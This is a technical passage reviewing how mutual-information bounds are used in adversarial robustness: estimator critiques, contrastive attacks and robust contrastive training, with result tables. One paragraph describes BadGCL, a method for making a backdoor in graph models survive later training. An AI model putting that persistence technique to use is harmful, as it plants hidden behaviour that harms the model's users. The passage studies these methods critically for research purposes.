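The experiments show that this training procedure makes encoders more robust than ordinary information maximisation does, but they don't isolate the reason. The procedure exposes the encoder to PGD perturbations throughout training, and that alone might explain the improvement. A useful control would use the same perturbations with an objective unrelated to mutual information.

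These results are from 2020 and come from a small network tested against a seven-step attack. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack would probably lower the robust accuracies. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench at the same budget is now 73.71%, for a model by Bartoldson and colleagues trained with labels and 300 million extra synthetic images. A modified version of that model reached the 75.28% mentioned earlier, but its accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification, so it ranks second on the leaderboard.

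### The direction of the bound

The theorem limits robust accuracy only with a known upper bound on worst-case information. MINE can't provide one, because its estimate is too low when the critic fails to capture some of the information. The DenseNet's estimate of 1.08 nats may mean that an attacker can reduce its information to that level, or that the true amount is larger. In the second case, the 77% limit could be false.

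The mistake is easy to see with InfoNCE. When K = 4, its value can't exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, and inserting this maximum into the theorem gives a robust accuracy of at most 90.3% for any encoder. When K = 2, the supposed limit falls to 60.2%, well below what existing models achieve, even though only the designer's choice of K has changed.

MINE has no such ceiling, but its estimates conflict with measured accuracy. With a budget of zero, the theorem limits clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues estimated at most 1.25 nats of ordinary information in the logits of normally trained networks, which would limit their clean accuracy to 84%. But the small supervised network in their training experiments reached 86.3%, and Bunzel lists 93.02% for a standard ResNet-18. By the sharper form of Fano's inequality, logits that support 93% accuracy must carry at least 1.90 nats. The critic must therefore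 have missed a substantial part of the information even without an attack, and there is no reason to trust it more on perturbed images.

If PGD fails to find the most damaging perturbations, the estimate is instead too high. This error loosens the upper limit on accuracy but does not invalidate it. Suppose an attacker could reduce the information to 0.5 nats but PGD reduces it only to 1.5. With a perfect critic, the computed limit would be 95% instead of 52%. Any perturbed distribution gives a valid limit, as long as one has an upper bound on the information that remains under it.

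A weak critic is harmless when the goal is instead to show that an encoder keeps information under attack, because it only understates what remains. But a failed search for the worst attack could make a fragile encoder look safe, just as gradient masking does in ordinary tests. The published estimates combine a critic that pushes the value down with a search that may leave it too high, so they are neither upper nor lower bounds on worst-case information. Freezing the critic for the final search can push the value down further, since an attack can lower a fixed critic's score without removing any information.

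One way to get a real upper bound is to count the possible outputs. If an attacker could move every image so that its representation was exactly one of three vectors, the remaining information could not exceed log 3, or 1.10 nats, and the limit would be 78%. The vectors would have to match exactly, because even tiny differences could identify the original image. Rounding the representation would make exact matches easier to produce, but the limit would then apply only to classifiers that use the rounded version.

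Other work avoids mutual information and bounds the error directly. If a cat picture and a dog picture are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same image, no classifier can be right about both. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) computed the lowest cross-entropy any classifier could achieve under attack on several real datasets. They found that robust training methods fell short of this optimum at larger budgets. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives lower bounds on the test error of any classifier under attack. Such bounds don't depend on how well a critic has been trained. But they describe the data and the attacker's budget, so they can't show whether a particular encoder has discarded information a robust classifier would need.

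## How is the bound used as an attack objective?

An attacker can run PGD on the InfoNCE loss instead of a classification loss. The attack then needs an encoder and unlabelled images, but no classifier. It lowers the bound on mutual information, but it can succeed completely without destroying any information. In attacks on training data, the attacker may also try to decrease or increase mutual information.

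### The contrastive attack

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, developed this attack to produce training data for robust encoders. They randomly alter an image twice, for example by cropping and recolouring it, to get two views, v and v′. A good encoder gives the two views similar vectors. The attack perturbs v so that the encoder matches it to some other image instead of to v′. Let z_δ be the vector for v + δ, z₁ the vector for v′, and z₂ to z_K the vectors for other images in the batch. The attacker looks for

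$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\delta), \qquad L(\delta) = -\log\frac{e^{s(z_\delta,z_1)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(z_\delta,z_j)/\tau}}.$$

Here s is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how much a difference in similarity matters.

The term log K doesn't depend on δ, so it drops out here as it does in training. The gradient of the loss is

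$$\nabla_\delta L = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=2}^{K} q_j\,\nabla_\delta\big[s(z_\delta,z_j)-s(z_\delta,z_1)\big],$$

where q_j is the probability that the softmax gives candidate j. Each negative pulls the perturbed view towards itself and away from v′, with a strength proportional to q_j.

The negatives therefore determine where PGD moves the view. With only one negative, PGD moves the view towards that image and away from v′, however different the two images are. This is because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which q₂ doesn't affect. With many negatives, the nearest ones dominate, especially at low temperatures. If two negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, the nearer one gets 2.2 times as much weight at τ = 0.5 and 55 times as much at τ = 0.1.

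A larger batch usually contains closer targets, but also more false negatives, which belong to the image's own class. An attack that makes one cat resemble another raises the contrastive loss but need not change a classifier's prediction. An attacker who has labels can exclude these false negatives.

The temperature also limits how far the bound can fall. Two cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so the loss can't exceed log K + 2/τ, and log K − L can't go below −2/τ. This limit is −4 nats at τ = 0.5 and −20 nats at τ = 0.1. A large drop in the bound may therefore reflect a low temperature more than a change in the representation.

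The value reached during the attack isn't a valid lower bound for the perturbed images. The attacker chooses δ after seeing the negatives, so the negatives are no longer independent of the perturbed view. A valid bound requires drawing new negatives after the attack.

### One example or a whole batch

Petrov and Kwiatkowska arrange attacks on encoders in a hierarchy of increasing generality. The simplest attacks use only a distance between representations. They push an image's vector as far as possible from its original position, or pull it towards the vector of a chosen target, as when a cat impersonates a dog. A more general attack maximises any loss that depends on a single perturbed image. With a classification loss this is ordinary PGD, and with a contrastive loss it is the attack of Kim and colleagues. The most general attacks perturb a whole batch at once to maximise a joint loss.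 A 2020 method by Ho and Vasconcelos, for example, takes one gradient step on

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\frac{e^{g(x_i)^\top g(x_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{g(x_j)^\top g(x_i')/\tau}},$$

where x_i′ is an unperturbed second view of x_i. Any attack on single examples is also a batch attack, with N = 1 or with losses that don't interact.

In this joint loss, each perturbed image is a candidate in every other image's task. Suppose a batch contains one cat and one dog. An attack on the cat alone moves its vector towards the dog's fixed vector. A joint attack can also move the dog's vector towards the cat's second view, which makes both matches wrong. The attack does the most damage when the two images' vectors swap positions.

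Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured how well distance attacks work on six self-supervised encoders and a supervised ResNet-50. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 colour levels. After 50 steps, the typical perturbed image was farther from its original than 99.9% of random pairs of images are from each other, on all seven encoders. The original was still the nearest neighbour for at most one image in a thousand. They also perturbed cat images to impersonate dogs and dog images to impersonate cats, which fooled a linear probe in 76% to 91% of cases, depending on the encoder.

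These figures probably understate the encoders' vulnerability. Each step changed a colour value by at most 0.001, so 50 steps could only just cover the budget. When the researchers doubled the budget to 0.10, the targeted attack became slightly weaker on all seven encoders, which suggests the attack had not converged. They used a contrastive batch attack only for training encoders, so the results don't show whether it does more damage than a distance attack.

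### An information estimate for one image

Mutual information is a property of distributions, so it isn't defined for one image x and its perturbed version x + δ. In *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore turn each image into a set of samples. Each filter in a network's first convolutional layer produces a feature map of the image. The researchers pair the maps of x with those of x + δ, treat the pairs as samples, and apply the MINE estimator. For networks without a convolutional layer, they use random projections of the image instead.

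Two attacks use the estimate as a measure of similarity. The attack on a classifier maximises the estimate while requiring a wrong label, so that the image changes as little as possible. The label-free attack minimises the estimate while requiring the model's loss to be no higher than before. Applied to an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, it searches for a very different input from which the network still reconstructs the original at least as well. The contrastive attack does almost the reverse, searching for a small change that raises the loss.

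The attack on classifiers succeeded on all 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average estimates were 51.29 for MNIST and 17.14 for CIFAR-10, compared with 28.28 and 13.69 when a fixed penalty enforced the wrong label. Hsu and colleagues recommend running the attack without the usual limit on perturbation size, so its success rate isn't comparable with results under a limit of 8/255.

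The estimates are too high to be reliable measurements of mutual information. On CIFAR-10 there were 96 pairs of maps. If these make up the whole distribution, the mutual information can't exceed log 96, or 4.56 nats. If they are a sample from a larger population, the theorem of McAllester and Stratos limits any guaranteed lower bound to about 14.1 nats. MINE's critic had probably fitted the individual pairs. The attack only needs the estimate to rank images usefully by similarity, and it may still do that.

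Hsu and colleagues used the label-free examples mainly as extra training data. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, adding them reduced the contrastive loss on test images from 0.290 to 0.268 and raised accuracy from 91.30% to 92.88%. The largest gain was a 73.5% reduction in one autoencoder's reconstruction error on SVHN, but adding Gaussian noise to the training images reduced it by 67.4%. For another autoencoder, training on the examples reduced the error by 36.1%, while noise increased it by about 30%. On Coil-20, a small set of object photographs, the attack succeeded on only 9% of images, and accuracy fell by two percentage points.

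### Does a successful attack destroy information?

With two equally likely labels, a classifier that always gives the correct one a probability of 99% has a cross-entropy of −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats. The classification bound on the information about the label is then log 2 − 0.01, or 0.68 nats. If an attack makes the classifier give the wrong label a probability of 99% every time, the cross-entropy rises to −log 0.01, or 4.61 nats, and the bound falls to −3.91 nats.

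Yet the attack has only swapped the labels, so the output still determines the label exactly. The true mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 nats, before and after the attack. A new critic trained on the attacked outputs learns to reverse the swap and restores the bound to 0.68 nats. The mutual information equals the bound plus the critic's error, so the attack lowered the bound only by raising that error, from 0.01 to 4.61 nats.

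An attack can increase the information that a classifier's decisions carry about the label. Suppose the clean classifier is right 90% of the time, so its decisions carry 0.37 nats. If an attacker who knows the correct labels makes every decision wrong, the decisions carry 0.69 nats, because the attacker used the labels to choose the perturbations. To destroy the information, the attacker should make the classifier wrong exactly half the time, which requires flipping 40% of all decisions rather than 90%.

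A deployed classifier isn't retrained during an attack, so a swap does as much harm as a loss of information. The difference matters when someone uses the fall in the bound to conclude that no other classifier could have done better. The same problem applies to contrastive attacks. If every cat trades places with a particular dog, a critic that accounts for the pairing can still match every image to its second view. Retraining the critic on attacked data and testing it on fresh examples can reveal surviving information, but the new critic may fail because it is too weak to find the pattern.

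### Upper bounds

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, developed an upper bound on mutual information because lower bounds are unsuitable for minimising it. Their bound also compares positive pairs with negatives:

$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[\log p(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}[\log p(y|x)].$$

Subtracting the mutual information from this expression leaves the average over y of log p(y) − E_{p(x)}[log p(y|x)]. Since p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over x and the logarithm is concave, this difference is never negative.

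The bound can be loose. For the noisy disk drive it is 0.88 nats, which is more than twice the true mutual information of 0.37 nats and more than the bit's entropy of 0.69 nats. For an exact copy it is infinite, because p(y|x) is zero for every mismatched pair.

It is more useful for an encoder that adds random noise of a known size. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, the terms that depend only on the noise cancel, and CLUB becomes

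$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g(X)-g(\tilde X)\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where X and X̃ are independent inputs and g gives the representation before the noise. An attacker who squeezes all the representations together reduces this bound, but one who only swaps them doesn't. Unlike a MINE estimate, its value under attack would give a valid limit on robust accuracy in the theorem of Zhu, Zhang and Evans.

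When p(y|x) is unknown, Cheng and colleagues replace it with a learned model q(y|x), and the guarantee disappears. With q(x,y) = q(y|x)p(x), the learned version equals

$$I(X;Y) + D\big(p(x)p(y)\,\|\,q(x,y)\big) - D\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,q(x,y)\big).$$

It remains an upper bound only if the model is at least as close to the true pairs as to independent ones. Otherwise it can fall below the mutual information, though by no more than the model's error, D(p(x,y)‖q(x,y)).

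An attack can make that error large. Suppose q assigns 99% probability to the matching label, as the classifier above does, and nobody updates it after the swap. The learned CLUB value drops from 2.30 nats to −2.30, although the mutual information is still 0.69. An upper bound with an outdated model therefore fails in the same way as a lower bound with an outdated critic.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use learned CLUB estimates to attack teams of AI agents that each control one unit in the strategy game StarCraft II. The attack splits a team into two groups and tries to reduce the information that passes between them. It uses CLUB scores to choose which numbers in each agent's observations to replace with zeros, and in practice these are mostly the ones that show the other group's units.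 It also sometimes replaces an agent's action with one chosen to reduce the estimated information between the groups' actions.

The attack hides part of an observation by setting it to zero. A constant carries no information, and by the data processing inequality, this can't increase the information in the observation. The guarantee holds even if every CLUB score is wrong, though the attack may then hide the wrong numbers.

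The reason for scoring each number separately is weaker. Lee and colleagues derive an upper bound on the total information from the individual scores plus a remainder, which was negligible in their experiments. But their proof assumes that conditioning on an additional variable never increases mutual information, which is false in general. For example, two independent coin flips share no information, but anyone who learns whether they match can work out one from the other.

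The researchers also trained teams against different versions of the observation attack and tested them with one randomly chosen unit disabled. In a battle between groups of eight marines, teams won 88.4% of the time when trained with zeros, 78.1% with Gaussian noise and 38.5% with a one-step gradient attack. Lee and colleagues suggest that noisy or adversarial values may leave some information in place, so the teams get less practice at working without it. In a second scenario with mixed units, training with zeros again gave the highest win rate (88.7%), but the gradient attack (77.6%) gave a higher rate than noise (71.9%). The noise result had a standard deviation of 22 points across runs.

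### Minimising information exactly

If the attacker knows the distribution of labels and data, no estimator is necessary. Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, study the problem

$$\min_{p(E|U,X)} I(U;\,X+E) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\|E\|^2\le D,$$

where U is the label or quantity of interest, X is the data and E is the perturbation. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. An attack that solves it does the most damage possible to the information itself, so it doesn't target a particular classifier. The researchers argue that this is also why such attacks transfer between systems.

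The attacker's problem has exact solutions for Gaussian and binary data. Suppose U is a standard Gaussian variable, X is an exact copy of it, and the allowed mean squared distortion D is 0.25. Adding independent Gaussian noise leaves 0.80 nats of mutual information. The best attack also partly cancels the signal and leaves 0.69 nats. When D is 1, the attacker can subtract the whole signal, which reduces the mutual information to zero.

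Yi and colleagues also conclude that redundant copies of the signal make attacks much harder. With n exact copies and a total budget D below n, their formula gives a minimum of ½ log(n/D). For D = 0.25, this is 0.69 nats with one copy and 3.00 nats with 100. They say this supports their hypothesis that neural networks are fragile because they compress images into a few features and ignore the redundant ones.

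The conclusion depends on how the attacker's total budget D grows with the number of copies n. The usual image attack limits the change to each colour value separately, so the total budget is larger when there are more values. If each copy adds 0.25 to the budget, then D = 0.25n and the minimum stays at 0.69 nats for any n, so exact redundancy offers no protection.

### Attacks on training data

Some attackers alter the training data instead of the input to a finished model. Unlearnable examples are training images with small perturbations that prevent a network from learning anything useful from them. People might use them to protect their photographs from companies that collect training data without permission. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the perturbations work by reducing the mutual information between a network's features for clean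 images and its features for altered ones.

The researchers compared nine such methods with random noise, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Because mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, they projected the features onto single dimensions and used histograms to estimate the information there. The abbreviations in the table are method names, and MI-UE is the researchers' own method.

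| Training data | Accuracy on clean test images (%) | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.11 | 0.675 |
| EM | 24.17 | 0.640 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 0.613 |
| REM | 22.94 | 0.629 |
| AR | 17.41 | 0.562 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 0.575 |
| GUE | 12.04 | 0.590 |
| TUE | 11.25 | 0.609 |
| AP | 11.21 | 0.587 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 0.497 |

Methods that reduced the mutual information estimate more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Three other estimators, including MINE, gave different values but a similar trend. Deeper networks showed larger drops in both. Linear classifiers trained on unlearnable data still reached over 30% accuracy. Zhu, Miao and colleagues use this as evidence against an earlier explanation that the perturbations work only by offering the network a simple linear shortcut.

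The correlation depends partly on the two extremes, random noise and MI-UE. Without them, it falls to 0.57 across the remaining eight methods. The size of the drop in the estimate is also a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Random noise reduced the estimate about half as much as EM did, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while EM lowered it by 70. A projection can lose information but not add it, so low values on single dimensions don't show that the full features share little information. The results make the estimate a plausible indicator of unlearnability, but they don't establish that lost information is the cause.

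MI-UE makes the features of images in the same class point in similar directions and those of different classes point in different directions, rather than optimising an estimate of mutual information. Its justification is a theorem that connects low mutual information to a small spread within each class, assuming that the features in a class are nearly Gaussian. However, spread alone can't determine mutual information. For example, dividing every feature by ten reduces the spread but leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the scaling is reversible.

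*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses InfoNCE to increase information, with the aim of making a backdoor last. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model output the attacker's chosen label whenever a trigger is present. The attacked model learns a series of tasks from graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations, and later training normally erases a backdoor planted during the first task. The attacker therefore tries to make the gradient from poisoned examples informative about the gradient from clean ones, so that methods for preserving old knowledge also preserve the backdoor.

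The objective compares the poisoned gradient with one positive and R negatives. Its bound is log(R+1) − L, the usual bound with K = R + 1. A lower bound suits an attacker who wants to raise mutual information. But the positive is the gradient over all the clean data, while the negatives are gradients over random subsets. Since these come from different distributions, a critic might tell them apart without using the poisoned gradient, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold.

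The attack was still effective. At the end of one test with 35 tasks, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the best earlier method. Average accuracy on clean data was 92.5%, against 92.8% for a model without the backdoor. Li and colleagues explain this persistence with a theorem, but it relies on the poisoned and clean gradients pointing in similar directions, so that one update lowers both losses. High mutual information between the gradients doesn't guarantee this. A poisoned gradient that always pointed directly away from the clean one would be as informative about it as one that pointed the same way, but training on clean data would then weaken the backdoor.

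## How is the bound used to train robust encoders?

Adversarial contrastive training alternates between perturbing images to increase the encoder's InfoNCE loss, which requires no labels, and updating the encoder to match each perturbed image with another version of the same image. On CIFAR-10, the best of these encoders are about as robust as a supervised network of the same size. The training raises a lower bound on the mutual information between clean and perturbed representations, but it also pushes each image's two representations together, which could explain the robustness by itself.

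### Self-supervised adversarial training

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned an encoder already trained without labels. They alternated between perturbing each image and adjusting the encoder to raise the InfoNCE bound on the mutual information between the representations of clean images and those of their perturbed versions, using other perturbed images as negatives. By the data processing inequality, a perturbed image's representation shares at least as much information with that image as with the clean image's representation. The InfoNCE bound is therefore also a lower bound on the quantity that Zhu, Zhang and Evans tried to keep large in the worst case, but only for the attack used in training.

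The attack moves an image's representation towards those of 300 training images from a different class by reducing the squared distances, without using the bound. It doesn't use the rest of the batch either, so the negatives stay independent of the perturbed image, unlike in a contrastive attack. Chen and colleagues describe the whole process as label-free, but it is unclear how to pick images from a different class without labels.

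Their best-known result compares a self-supervised encoder with a supervised one of the same design, before any of this fine-tuning. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each image by a vote among the 75 training images with the closest representations. For each encoder, they attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier had labelled correctly, using ten steps and a budget of 0.03 (about 8 colour levels). The classifier still labelled 51.9% of them correctly with the self-supervised encoder and 18.7% with the supervised one. Accuracy without an attack was 84.6% and 92.0% respectively, so about 44% and 17% of all test images would be labelled correctly under attack.

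The attack was weak by later standards. Doubling both the budget and the number of steps lowered the supervised encoder's accuracy only from 18.7% to 15.4%. By contrast, when Kim and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.00% for an ordinary supervised network and 0.63% for SimCLR. The difference between the two encoders may therefore reflect where this attack fails more than which encoder is robust.

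Fine-tuning made the self-supervised encoders more resistant to the same attack but slightly reduced their clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the method still did worse than supervised adversarial training. It compared better on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones.

### The min-max algorithm

Kim and colleagues put the contrastive loss into both halves of adversarial training. Their method, RoCL, trains an encoder from scratch as follows:

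1. Take two randomly altered views of an image, v and v′.
2. Run the contrastive attack from the previous section on v, with a budget of 8/255, to get a perturbed view, v*.
3. Compute a loss that treats both v′ and v* as positives for v. Add a second loss, with weight λ, that requires v* to match v′.
4. Update the encoder to reduce the total, along with the projector, a small network between the encoder and the loss. Repeat with the next batch.
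5. After training, discard the projector, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its representations with labels.

If z, z′ and z* are the vectors for the three views, the first loss in step 3 is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z,z')/\tau}+e^{s(z,z^*)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z')/\tau}+e^{s(z,z^*)/\tau}+\sum_{j} e^{s(z,z_j)/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over the negatives. This loss is already small when v matches only one of its two positives, so it doesn't force v* to stay close. The second loss does. The first loss also doesn't fit the usual bound. If all K candidates get the same score, log K minus this loss is log 2, although a critic that can't tell the candidates apart should give zero.

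With a ResNet-18, RoCL had 83.7% clean accuracy and 40.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Supervised adversarial training gave 81.6% and 44.5%. When RoCL's linear classifier was also trained on perturbed images, its robust accuracy rose to 47.7%. Neither model was trained against attacks that limit the total change across all colour values. Under one such attack, RoCL had 76.2% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the supervised model.

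An ablation by Kim and colleagues helps show what the bound contributes. They replaced the contrastive loss in step 2 with the mean squared distance between representations and kept the rest of the training the same. Robust accuracy was almost unchanged (40.1%), and clean accuracy rose to 88.4%. Cosine similarity worked much worse as an attack, with 9.3% robust accuracy. They conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective choice, but at the standard budget it improves robust accuracy over squared distance by only 0.15 percentage points.

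### ACL and batch normalisation

In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of adding perturbations to SimCLR. One variant perturbs both views of each image, and another perturbs only one. Their preferred method, ACL, computes one contrastive loss on two clean views and another on two perturbed views, then adds the two losses.

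ACL keeps separate batch normalisation for clean and perturbed images. Batch normalisation rescales the activations inside a network using their average and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The average and spread differ between clean and perturbed images, so a shared set of statistics fits neither well. After contrastive training, fine-tuning the whole network adversarially with labels gave 52.8% accuracy under PGD with separate normalisation and 40.1% with shared normalisation. Starting from random weights, with no contrastive training, gave 49.4%, which is better than the shared version.

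A trained ACL encoder has two sets of normalisation parameters, one learned by minimising an InfoNCE loss on clean views and the other by minimising one on perturbed views. It can run with either set and shares all its other weights between them. Jiang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained an ordinary linear classifier on each version. With the clean parameters, accuracy was 91.0% on clean images and 0.2% under attack. With the adversarial parameters, it was 79.8% on clean images and 30.3% under attack.

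ACL is most useful when labels are scarce. With labels for 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and the rest unlabelled, it reached 75.7% clean and 50.7% robust accuracy, compared with 41.9% and 30.5% for an earlier semi-supervised method.

### AdvCL and asymmetric InfoNCE

Robustness learned on a contrastive task can be lost when someone trains a classifier on top of the encoder, because telling images apart is a different task from recognising classes. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes AdvCL to address this. AdvCL perturbs the whole image instead of a random crop, since attackers will target whole images. It adds a view that contains only the image's fine detail, extracted with a Fourier transform. It also groups the training images into clusters with a separately trained network, and trains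 the encoder to predict each image's cluster as a label.

Fan and colleagues report that AdvCL, with an ordinary linear classifier, was 3.44 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than earlier self-supervised methods. But the clusters they used came from a network trained on ImageNet, so AdvCL had learned indirectly from more than a million additional images. In later AutoAttack tests without ImageNet, AdvCL was no more accurate than ACL on CIFAR-10, but it reached 45.3% on STL-10, compared with 33.2% for ACL.

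Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, identify a conflict in the training that they call identity confusion. If the attack moves a cat's perturbed view next to a dog, training pulls the cat's clean view towards the perturbed view, and so towards the dog. But it also pushes the clean view away from the dog, because the dog is a negative.

Their first remedy is to move the perturbed view's vector more than the clean one's. They weight the gradient of each similarity by α for the clean vector and 1 − α for the perturbed one. α starts below one half and rises toward it as the two vectors get closer during training. This changes the update but not the value of the loss, so for a given encoder the bound log K − L is the same for any α.

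Yu and colleagues' second remedy treats a perturbed view as an especially hard negative for the images it resembles, and gives those pairs more weight. The proof of the InfoNCE bound doesn't cover this version, because it requires the positive and the negatives to have equal weight in the denominator. They found that the new losses improved on RoCL and AdvCL.

### DynACL

SimCLR's random alterations are severe. A crop can keep as little as a tenth of the image, and the colours may change or disappear. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, found that these alterations help an encoder learn useful features but harm its robustness. By one statistical measure, these alterations put the training images six times as far from the test images as the milder alterations used in supervised adversarial training do. Some images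 also contain black or white regions, so crops from different classes can be identical, and no encoder can separate them.

Halving the strength of the alterations helps ACL only a little, raising its accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 41.8%, compared with 46.2% for supervised training. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, instead starts at full strength and reduces it every 50 epochs until almost nothing remains but horizontal flips. Over the same period, it shifts weight from the clean contrastive loss to the adversarial one. DynACL reached 45.0%.

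An extended version, DynACL++, adds a short final phase of training. Unlike AdvCL, it clusters clean images by the encoder's own representations of them. It then trains the network to predict each image's cluster even when the image is attacked. This phase added less than an hour to DynACL's 29.4 hours of training. Adding only this phase to ACL would have raised its result to 43.2%. Combined with the gradual weakening of the alterations, it gave 46.5%.

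### Accuracy under AutoAttack

Luo and colleagues also tested the earlier methods with the same network, a ResNet-18. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack at the standard budget. The first two protocols freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on clean or perturbed images. The third starts from the encoder and trains the whole network adversarially with labels.

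| Method | Linear classifier, clean training | Linear classifier, adversarial training | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35 / 46.23 | 83.22 / 47.00 | 80.23 / 48.96 |
| RoCL | 77.90 / 26.12 | 75.62 / 29.69 | 78.51 / 45.02 |
| ACL | 79.32 / 37.62 | 76.57 / 40.91 | 82.11 / 49.46 |
| AdvCL without ImageNet | 73.23 / 37.46 | 73.15 / 37.28 | 82.31 / 48.58 |
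| AdvCL with ImageNet | 80.85 / 42.57 | 79.41 / 42.54 | 83.27 / 49.97 |
| DynACL | 77.41 / 45.04 | 72.87 / 45.72 | 81.84 / 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 / 46.46 | 78.84 / 47.95 | 81.94 / 50.31 |

RoCL's 26.1% is far below the 40.3% that Kim and colleagues measured with PGD. The two models are not the same, since their clean accuracies differ by six points, but AutoAttack is stronger than PGD and probably accounts for much of the drop. ACL's 37.6% under AutoAttack, however, is higher than the 30.3% that Jiang and colleagues measured under PGD with a linear classifier. The two groups must have used different settings, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between papers.

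DynACL++ was the first self-supervised method to beat supervised adversarial training in this comparison, but only by 0.23 points and with lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the supervised network remained ahead, 23.3% to 20.1%. On STL-10, where the supervised network had few labels, DynACL++ led 47.2% to 29.2%. The methods differed less after full fine-tuning with labels. Even RoCL came within four points of the supervised network, and the best contrastive starting point added only 1.6 points.

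*C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) reports a higher figure, but it is doubtful. The method trains an encoder to match each original image with two perturbed versions made by different attacks. The reported accuracy for a ResNet-50 is 68.7% under PGD but only 55.3% under a one-step attack, which is a symptom of gradient masking or a badly tuned PGD attack. The ResNet-50 also scored 15.6% under PGD before any robust training, when it should have scored almost zero. The paper gives no AutoAttack results. The best supervised models, trained on much more data, now exceed 73% under AutoAttack.

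### From contrastive loss to classification loss

A robust classifier needs a low classification loss under attack, and the encoder's training never measures that. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Learning With Theory Guarantee*, try to bound the later loss using the earlier one. Let L_a be the InfoNCE loss when an attack a perturbs the positive. Let D_a measure how far the attack shifts the overall distribution of representations, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their theorem bounds the adversarial loss of the best linear classifier by

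$$\max_a\Big\{L_a+\big(1+e^{2/\tau}\big)D_a\Big\}-\log\beta,$$

plus terms that vanish as the number of negatives grows. In the ordinary loss, β is the number of negatives.

The theorem assumes that the two items in a positive pair are independent images from the same class. In practice they are two views of one image, so the assumption introduces label information that the training doesn't have.

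The stated constant also can't be right. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the encoder maps them to opposite unit vectors that don't change under any allowed perturbation. A linear classifier can then bring the adversarial loss arbitrarily close to zero. But with τ = 0.5 and many negatives, the formula gives about −0.67, and a loss can't be negative. Adding the entropy of the labels, log 2 here, removes the contradiction.

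Even with that correction, the bound is loose. At τ = 0.5, D_a is multiplied by about 56, so a shift of only 0.05 adds 2.8 nats to the bound, more than the 2.3-nat loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

Tran and colleagues added a second network during training to estimate and reduce the shift. This changed robust accuracy under PGD by between −0.2 and +0.3 percentage points. Adding a contrastive loss on clean images, as ACL does, helped more. With an adversarially trained linear classifier, it raised clean accuracy from 66.3% to 81.4% and robust accuracy from 42.7% to 45.7%.

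Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, give a simpler bound in which log K − L appears directly. They assume that the classifier's loss changes by at most C times the distance that the representation moves. An attack can then raise the average classification loss by at most

$$C\sqrt{2-2\tau(\log K-L)},$$

where L is the contrastive loss between clean and perturbed representations under the worst allowed attack.

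The key step is easy to derive for the standard InfoNCE loss. The critic is the cosine similarity s divided by τ, so

$$\begin{aligned}
\log K-L &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{s_1}{\tau}-\log\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}\Big]\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{s_1}{\tau}-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{s_j}{\tau}\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave. If the negatives have an average similarity of at least zero and log K − L is positive, the average similarity of positive pairs is at least τ(log K − L). The squared distance between two unit vectors with similarity s is 2 − 2s, which gives the expression under the square root.

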